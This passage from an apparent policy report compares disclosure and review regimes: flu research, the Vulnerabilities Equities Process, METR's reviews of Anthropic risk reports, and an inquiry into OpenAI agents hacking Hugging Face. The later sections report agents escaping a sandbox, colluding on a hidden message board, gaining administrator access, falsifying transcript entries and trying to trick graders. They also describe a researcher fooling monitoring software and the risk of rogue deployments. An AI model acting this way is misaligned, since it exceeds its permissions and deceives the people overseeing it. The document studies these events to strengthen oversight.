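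Osterholm objected that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research, so the board's decision would affect their own work. He also complained that nobody from front-line surveillance had tested the claim that the data would help there, and that the security briefing had ignored the danger of careless or rogue scientists. He thought officials were looking more for a way out of an awkward situation than for a careful assessment of the risks, though he did not allege a sinister motive.

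Amy Patterson, the NIH official he had written to, denied that the agency had designed the meeting to reach any particular outcome. She replied that NIH had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comments from Osterholm. She said that a US agriculture official and a senior WHO official had represented surveillance and control, and that other members had found the security briefing thorough. She answered the complaint about a lack of disinterested experts by saying that the board's own members were experts, chosen for their ability to give impartial advice.

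NIH also had a conflict of interest. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) describes the papers as "NIH-funded research", and NIH staff organised the meeting to review them. A finding that the work was too dangerous to publish would have reflected badly on NIH, which had funded it. Formally, the board was independent, and the health department, not NIH, convened it and made the decision. But NIH is part of that department. Patterson defended the members' impartiality, but this does not settle whether they heard a balanced selection of evidence.

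The voting record is evidence against the strongest version of Osterholm's complaint, that NIH's role guaranteed a convenient answer. The same board, advising the same agency, had unanimously opposed full publication in December, and Osterholm himself supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper. His procedural point still applies to AI, where many of the people best able to assess a finding work for developers or hope to.

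### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The government has a larger stake when it wants to use the secret itself. A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. An agency that finds one can report it to the maker, who can then protect every user, or keep it secret and use it to break into the computers of criminals and foreign governments. The US government decides which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

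The government created the process in 2010 but kept its existence secret until 2014. A lawsuit made the charter public in 2016. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes a review board whose members include the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy. Since 2017 the National Security Council has overseen it. When civil liberties groups read the original charter, they objected that only government agencies took part and that nobody seemed to represent the public.

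The agency that finds a flaw submits a description and recommends disclosure or secrecy. The other agencies have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work. If they cannot agree, the board votes. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw must report it within seven business days. The board reconsiders each withheld flaw every year. If criminals or a foreign government start to exploit a withheld flaw, members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

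Under the revised charter of 2017, the agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. They weigh the flaw's value for their own operations against how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the same flaw. They also consider the effects on business and on relations with other countries. How the board weighs these factors is not public. Katie Moussouris, formerly a senior security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that it has a reliable method, because even software companies struggle to judge how dangerous the flaws in their own products are.

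The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, appears to contain the latest published count of disclosed vulnerabilities. The government disclosed 39 in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and ten had come up in earlier years. The office did not know how many the makers had since repaired, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

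The document also omits the number of flaws the agencies kept. Officials had previously claimed that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If the 39 were exactly 90% of that year's reviews, the agencies withheld about four, but nobody can check this from the published figures. The total would also leave out flaws exempt from review, such as those an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government under certain agreements.

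Written rules did not ensure that agencies followed them. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 the NSA was the only agency that reviewed the software flaws it knew of, and it did so internally. Most of the process is still policy, not law, so an administration can change it. But a government's interests do not always favour secrecy. In *After the Flood* (2026), written with the cybersecurity scholar Jason Healey, Daniel recalls that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to report them. The reason to be cautious about government reviewers, including AI testing institutes, is that outsiders cannot tell which interest prevailed in a particular decision.

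### Getting withheld material to those who need it

The flu board had no channel for sensitive details, but computer security has several. Under the VEP, agencies can tell selected organisations about a flaw without publishing it. In 2026 the White House set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI models discover. The Treasury, the Department of War and the cybersecurity agency CISA run it with voluntary help from companies. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and passes the details to software makers through an existing platform, but companies still need to consider liability and confidentiality before they take part.

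It is usually clear who needs to know about a software flaw, which gives these channels an advantage the flu board lacked. A software maker already holds the code and can repair its own product. The details of the flu experiments might have helped laboratories and health officials in many countries, and someone would have had to vet each recipient and keep the material secure afterwards.

Who should receive an AI finding depends on its content. If a tester finds a way around one developer's classifiers, that developer needs the exact method, and rivals with similar classifiers may need it too. A health agency preparing for misuse of a model may need to know which steps in making a weapon the model can help with, but not to see the transcript that proves it. A reviewer could therefore publish the conclusion, give a fuller description to a vetted group and reserve the most dangerous material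 for a few people. The recipients and legal terms have to be ready before the tests begin, or the reviewer may face the flu board's choice between publishing everything and telling almost nobody.

Recipients also need to be able to act on the findings. Microsoft found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in its SharePoint software through Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April 2026 alone. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recording of a company meeting in May, which shows that Microsoft was finding bugs faster than it could fix them. A manager told staff to treat 31 May as the day the rest of the world would catch up.

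### What carries over to AI findings

The criteria for restricting a flu paper need little change. A working group of the flu board proposed four attributes of H5N1 research that might justify restricted circulation, according to slides published by NIH:

- The work produces a strain that could do substantial harm to large populations.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Countermeasures are unavailable, limited or vulnerable.
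- Misuse would require little further information and only readily accessible skills, materials or technology.

A reviewer could ask much the same about a model's ability to help with biological weapons. The answers would go out of date sooner, because developers can change their safeguards at any time and each new model may reduce the skill that an attacker needs. One careful review can settle whether to publish a paper, because its content stays the same, whereas a capability finding applies to a particular model tested with particular methods and safeguards, and AI developers produce new findings several times a year. Even in the flu case, Fouchier told the March meeting about a further result that was not in his manuscript, and Osterholm asked how the board would handle the next slightly different paper.

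Secrecy can also lose its value within months. Software researchers have traditionally given companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In November 2026 Anthropic cut its period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Google's Project Zero plans to reduce its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Likewise, if a developer redacts a finding because no other model has the capability it describes, the redaction may protect nobody once rival models have it.

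This is a reason to give redactions an expiry date or a fixed date for review. The VEP offers some evidence that reconsideration has an effect, since the agencies had earlier decided to keep secret ten of the 39 flaws disclosed in 2023. A yearly review would be too slow for many AI findings, though, and a committee that debates each case would struggle with the volume in cybersecurity. Participants in Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. Most of these would never have gone to the VEP, but the number shows how quickly AI can produce more findings than a case-by-case procedure can handle.

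Fixed deadlines suit findings about gaps that a developer can close. When anyone can download a model, the developer cannot fix the copies people already have, so a method of getting weapons knowledge out of the model may remain hazardous for as long as people keep them.

The greatest difference is in who wants secrecy. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, and the government considered whether to restrain them. Under the VEP, agencies decide whether to disclose information they already hold. An AI developer may want to keep an unwelcome finding private, in which case a reviewer who can only recommend redactions is of little use. Neither the flu board nor the VEP shows how a reviewer could get a private company to grant full access and the freedom to speak.

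## METR's review of Anthropic's risk reports

Since August 2025, Anthropic has voluntarily let METR read complete versions of some of its risk reports, compare them with the public versions and tell readers whether the cuts were reasonable. This is the closest existing case of an outsider judging a frontier developer's redactions.

### Four criteria for a redaction

Anthropic's pilot report dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, corrupt its successors' training data. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It based this partly on capability findings that Opus 4 often failed at tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work and could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

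METR began its official review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025. A small team received the complete report, a draft with Anthropic's proposed cuts and a review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team. They could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts under four criteria, provided that it revealed nothing confidential.

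Scope means the general nature and extent of the redactions. METR called them relatively small and said they covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of Anthropic's internal research. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which assures readers that the rest of the text is unaffected.

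Under the second criterion, justification, the reviewer says whether it agrees with the company's public reasons for cutting text. METR agreed that everything Anthropic had cut fell under one of its two stated grounds, misuse or commercial sensitivity, though a commercially sensitive passage can still be what the public most needs to read.

The balancing test addresses that problem by weighing the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. METR thought the balance was reasonable because its impression in each case was that disclosure would have had a marginal or negative effect on transparency or safety. METR could hardly explain each judgment without describing the withheld passages, so it gave readers few reasons for its conclusion.

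A redaction is material if it matters to the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report. In practice METR applied this criterion more broadly, because the most important redactions concerned claims that it accepted. Anthropic had used redacted information to rule out a dramatic jump in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, including an estimate of the growth in effective compute, the amount of computation that a fixed set of algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. If Opus 4 was only a moderate step beyond a familiar model, it was less likely to have unexpected abilities. METR also relied on redacted details about Opus 4.1 when it agreed that the report's conclusions applied to that model.

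METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information for the public. Anthropic then added that it had shared an estimate of the scale-up with METR, along with some details on how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, but it kept the estimate and details private. METR considered that appropriate and said that no other cuts were material to its assessment. Readers could now see which part of the argument relied on unpublished evidence and that METR had seen that evidence, but METR could not directly verify the estimate.

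A reviewer cannot tell whether the complete text is accurate just by comparing the two texts. METR therefore asked Anthropic to respond to a checklist of assumptions about the model and its training. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published its review. That employee's account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's answers. METR was not allowed to publish those answers.

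The checklist exposed one mistake. Developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and training that penalises such signs can teach the model to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report.

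### The five cuts in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with five redactions, each marked in a footnote. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same four criteria and checked the reason given for each redaction. Anthropic had attributed four of them to "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of these passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. The distinction matters because readers see only the stated reason, and protecting a company's own security is different from protecting the public.

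METR accepted all five cuts and said that the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions. It also thought Anthropic could publish part of one redacted passage with little downside. METR could only recommend this because it had no power to release the passage. It repeated the recommendation in its review of a revised draft that Anthropic sent on 3 March.

In the 2025 pilot, METR showed its criticisms to Anthropic, which corrected many of the problems, and METR then published a review of only the final draft. The published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version. This exchange improved Anthropic's report but hid from readers how much METR's criticisms had changed it. To address this, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised drafts in 2026, when Anthropic's revisions resolved two significant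 and six minor issues. METR (2026) recommended the review of the original.

### The missing survey answer

In February 2026 Anthropic also published the first of the broader risk reports that it expects to issue every three to six months. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or any of its less capable models would lead to a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

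Anthropic's models had done so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its software tools. Five initially answered something other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant.

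| Answer | Initially | After Anthropic's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic explained that the five participants had either been considering an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its risk report stated, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short, and that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered the public statement inaccurate and suggested saying that 15 participants saw less than a 50% chance that the model met the threshold and one had not directly answered.

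METR (2026) considered the miscounted answer a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it. It again published two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that assumed Anthropic had made the correction. It recommended the first review, so its criticism would remain on record even if Anthropic changed the text.

METR had missed the problem two months earlier, when it reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which relied on the same survey. In that March review, METR wrote that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. METR had the unredacted report, but it did not include the missing answer. The error emerged only in the second review, for which Anthropic supplied the survey questions and details of the follow-up. A reviewer therefore needs the underlying data as well as the unredacted report. Even for the second review, METR received only summaries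 of the follow-up conversations.

Sixteen negative answers would still have been weak evidence. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as someone who saw none. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting staff enter any percentage. METR also thought the wording might encourage low estimates, because a table heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

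METR also questioned whether the conclusion followed from the survey. Models that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction of research could still speed up AI progress enormously, so the danger could exist without full automation.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating research in a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. A reviewer deciding before the model's release would not have had those months of experience to draw on.

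### Evidence that left no mark

Anthropic based the section on automated research largely on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its work, and the survey itself. The section had no redactions for METR to judge, whereas the earlier sabotage report had five, so comparing redaction counts could mislead readers about which document was more open. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the unpublished evidence. It had set the same limit in March for information it received in private correspondence.

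This is a serious gap, because a company can withhold information by redacting a finished report or by never including it. Readers lose the same information either way, but only a redaction leaves a mark that a reviewer can assess. If reviewers judge only redactions, a company with an unwelcome result has a reason to leave it out of the first draft. The review then covers only some omissions, and readers cannot tell whether the others were justified.

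In private correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed two facts that its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 had left out without marking the omissions. Anthropic had published results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. It told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at the task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to suspect errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also said that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, although a basic human check suggested that these were no more worrying than the others. METR included both disclosures in its public review.

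Unpublished evidence can also favour the company. For the review of the section on automated research, Anthropic privately gave METR material including an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this material added meaningful evidence that the risk was low. An omission therefore does not prove concealment, but this one left readers with a weaker argument than METR had seen.

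METR partly made up for the gap by listing the kinds of private evidence it had received and trying to show where that evidence had influenced its conclusions. It also reported that Anthropic's public summaries of the survey and the monitoring were generally consistent with the private evidence it had seen. To close the gap, a reviewer would need to ask for all the evidence behind a finding, then say whether the company should have published any of the evidence it left out.

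### A veto that Anthropic did not use

METR and Anthropic had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic could check each review before publication. For the pilot, METR said there was an informal understanding that the check was meant to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve conclusions. Anthropic did not ask for any changes.

The terms METR disclosed in 2026 gave Anthropic more power. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's reviews, though METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic could also veto publication altogether. METR said the veto existed because the process was still a pilot, and it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. The terms for its embedded assessments later did this.

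Anthropic used these powers very little. In March, METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail. Anthropic redacted nothing from the May review.

The agreement also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This gave a reason not to use the veto, because people who knew about a review would notice if it never appeared and would probably suspect bad news. They still could not learn what METR had found.

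METR's reviews show that an outsider can check marked redactions and publish useful criticism without leaking secrets. But Anthropic had invited the reviewer and could have stopped each of the 2026 reviews. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to let METR publish a finding that a model was dangerous. Anthropic did not use its veto, which is evidence that it tolerated criticism of its reasoning, but it is unknown how it would respond if a reviewer rejected its conclusion. A less willing developer could have refused to take part.

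METR has since applied similar methods to four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic wrote the four criteria into version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the policy, outside reviewers receive the full risk report except for cuts that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret, but Anthropic promises not to restrict them otherwise, even if they criticise its conduct during the review.

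That promise seems to conflict with the general veto Anthropic held over METR's reviews in March and May, after the policy had taken effect. The policy did not require those reviews, and both sides regarded the arrangement as experimental, so Anthropic may not have broken a commitment. Still, METR had less freedom than the policy promises reviewers. The May review appeared about nine weeks after Anthropic supplied the supporting evidence, so 30 days may be too short for a review that involves back-and-forth with the developer.

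Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires an outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, and one way to cross it is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

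A report is significantly redacted if the cuts prevent a reader from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with its conclusions. Any of four parties can make that judgement: Anthropic's chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

These conditions leave out two important cases. A model could give dangerous help with biological weapons long before it could replace Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report without an outside review. The second condition also refers to redactions, so it does not clearly cover evidence that Anthropic never put in the report.

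The Trust can fill some of these gaps. Since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April, it has been able to request a public or private review of any risk report (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust must also approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there.

Version 3.4 added a requirement to disclose the existence of each redaction. Anthropic says it will try to give a brief reason for each one, and that its previous risk report already met the new standard. The same version weakened an internal check, in which Anthropic relies on employees who read the full report to object if the public version omits too much. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance, but the minimum is now 200 employees. The company cited its growth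 and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change.

All of this remains voluntary, and Anthropic's leadership and board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. In its assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI welcomed the risk reports for increasing transparency but noted that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

The August 2026 report gave the Trust a good reason to use its new power. Constantin reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low and disclosed an internal model it did not plan to release. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says the Trust had not requested an outside review and recommends that it do so next time at the latest.

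METR continued to review Anthropic's work without such a request. Its November analysis of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was a harder test of attestation because it was heavily redacted. Readers had to take METR's word for much more of the argument than in March, when METR had been able to tell them that the five missing passages made little difference to its conclusions.

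## METR's investigations inside AI companies

METR's reviews for Anthropic began with a text Anthropic had written. In 2026 METR also conducted two investigations in which its staff gathered evidence inside AI companies and wrote the reports themselves. The first assessed four developers at once. The second, conducted with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack another company. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own.

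### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, on the risk that AI agents working inside a developer intentionally cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily. Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes the project as a pilot (2026).

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how its staff used them. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over that report.

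This approval power differs from Anthropic's redaction right over METR's reviews because private evidence stays out of the public report until the company agrees to include it. Readers may therefore see no sign that an item was withheld, as with the evidence that Anthropic never put in its risk reports. Although the company cannot change the report's conclusions, it can withhold the evidence that would make them convincing.

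METR organised its findings around the means, motive and opportunity for agents to cause harm. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises them.

METR assessed the agents' means using four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary's actions.

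To assess motive, METR collected incidents from system cards, the companies' private reports and its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The evidence on opportunity came partly from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, the human equivalent of a chain of thought. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. This depends on METR's conclusion that none of the companies' best models could reason at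 length without writing the reasoning down, which was based on information about the models' architecture and which the public has to take on trust.

Overall, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies were plausibly both able and motivated to launch a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates without any human knowing about or allowing it. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

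This finding was less comfortable for the companies than METR's earlier one, which agreed with Anthropic that various risks were very low. It shows that developers will sometimes give an outsider deep access without controlling the conclusions. But METR's summary states the conclusion for AI companies in general, so no single company had to answer for it. A report that named one developer as much more dangerous than its rivals would have been a harder test of the arrangement.

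METR says the access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. It also thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than reports on single models at release, at least for misalignment.

### What METR and Redwood agreed to investigate

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some safeguards switched off. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate had been using an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

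On 28 July METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which sets out the questions that a thorough outside inquiry should answer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the central questions are what motives lay behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The next day, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on an inquiry narrower than the one METR had described.

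Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist did the work and published the results on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list seven questions that OpenAI agreed they could answer:

- Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only being tested?
- What instructions had the agents received?
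- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did that reasoning change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
- Did the test itself, a benchmark called ExploitGym, contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble those in METR's post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is fair because the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. METR had also wanted to know how the behaviour arose during training, but the agreement left that out. The inquiry could therefore establish that a flawed benchmark had contributed to the behaviour, but could not examine whether OpenAI's training had.

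The agreement also excluded METR's questions about whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Other excluded topics were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. That is why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's summary of the inquiry (2026) give the period as 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not pursue either fact, although OpenAI had already made both public at a security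 conference in early August.

These limits affected even the answers to permitted questions. Agents on the message board often carried out assignments from other agents. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior, but the investigators could not look into it. OpenAI also told them that the main model was a research model not intended for production. They could not investigate whether it might still influence commercial models, for instance by generating their training data.

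### The data OpenAI supplied

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six. Events between the visits show how much the choice of data can matter.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether these were representative, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI traced six with a more careful search, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter. Most messages about the attack had apparently come from agents whose transcripts the investigators did not have.

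For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board. The investigators drew another random sample and concluded that the agents in their combined set of about 1,300 transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because some transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimated that the set recorded slightly more than 90% of that activity.

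The larger set also made new findings possible. For example, the investigators report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They could not have calculated this share from 285 transcripts, especially since selecting transcripts for signs of intrusion would miss many of the agents that stayed out.

There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead anyone. Its own investigation was still under way, and the company helped measure the problem and then corrected it. But if the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the public would have received a report based on a partial selection, even if OpenAI had redacted nothing.

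The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the participating agents, so they could not test how it behaved when conditions changed. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but could not retrieve it themselves. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurances that they were missing no critical steps from those earlier days and that nobody had redacted the transcripts, although they noticed no sign of redaction.

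The three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for free, and the investigators took no payment.

Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues caught no outright lies but could not rule them out. They also say that they could not have completed the investigation in the available time without AI.

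### What OpenAI could remove

The agreement guaranteed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but otherwise "OpenAI was able to redact any non-public information from this post." This right was as broad as Anthropic's right to redact METR's review of automated research, and it covered most of the evidence because the transcripts and messages were private.

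METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording that would show readers where OpenAI had removed material. The published report notes, for instance, that OpenAI cut some context on how the main model was trained and used, and some figures on the size of the experiments. The stated reason in both cases was intellectual property.

At the top of the report, the investigators state that, except where the text notes a cut, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This materiality statement covers only unmarked redactions, so a reader who wants to know whether a marked one matters has to look for a comment beside it. The investigators do say that some removed details about technical interruptions were not material. They make no such comment beside the cut about how the main model was trained, the passage that readers interested in the causes would most want to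 see.

The statement also does not specify how many unmarked redactions there were. In its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, by contrast, METR could confirm that the company had marked every redaction.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators responded by making corrections and editing its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Authors often accept comments from the people they write about, and these comments may have made the report more accurate. But changes in emphasis can affect what readers take away, and a materiality statement about redactions does not cover those changes.

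### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report on the same day the investigators published their 91-page report. OpenAI used the investigators' findings in its analysis, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report and had agreed not to check its claims, so they could not respond to it.

| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warnings | An outage on 4 July and the security investigation that followed | The same events, and an alert on 27 June after which staff let the test continue |
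| Purpose of the attack | Mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked | To find or steal solutions to the tasks |
| Tampering with records | At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see |
| Organisation of the agents | One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group | A general account of the message board and how it developed |
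| Compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | Outside the scope | Agents gained administrator access on 19 July |
| Role of training | Outside the scope | Training had rewarded some cheating and some probing of restricted systems |

Some of the most damaging facts appear only in OpenAI's account. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the compromise of early July, incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also discloses that the agents that gained administrator access on 19 July ran on a different internal model, from the same family as its next model, Astra.

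OpenAI also reports on the training question, which it had kept out of the inquiry. During one training run that contributed to the main model, the model probed systems it was not supposed to touch increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI chose to publish these results, but it also chose which training runs to describe and how to measure the behaviour, and METR and Redwood did not check the results.

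OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but the effectiveness of safeguards was outside METR and Redwood's scope. In October an employee from each organisation spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Those results are a reason to want an independent test of OpenAI's claim about its monitoring, though they do not show that the claim was wrong.

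The two accounts of the agents' purpose may be partly compatible. Greenblatt says the reason agents gave most often in their reasoning was to learn how to trick the scorer, and that another was to find solutions to particular tasks. The difference in emphasis still matters, because hiding the answers better would remove much of the incentive if agents mainly wanted to steal them. Agents that set out to deceive a grader also threaten the records people use to supervise them.

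The disagreement over tampering is harder to resolve. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they received. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI may mean that its graders and monitors use different logs from those transcripts, in which case both statements could be true. The answer affects how far anyone can rely on monitoring, which is central to OpenAI's plan to prevent another incident. A joint review of the two drafts might have settled the disagreement before publication.

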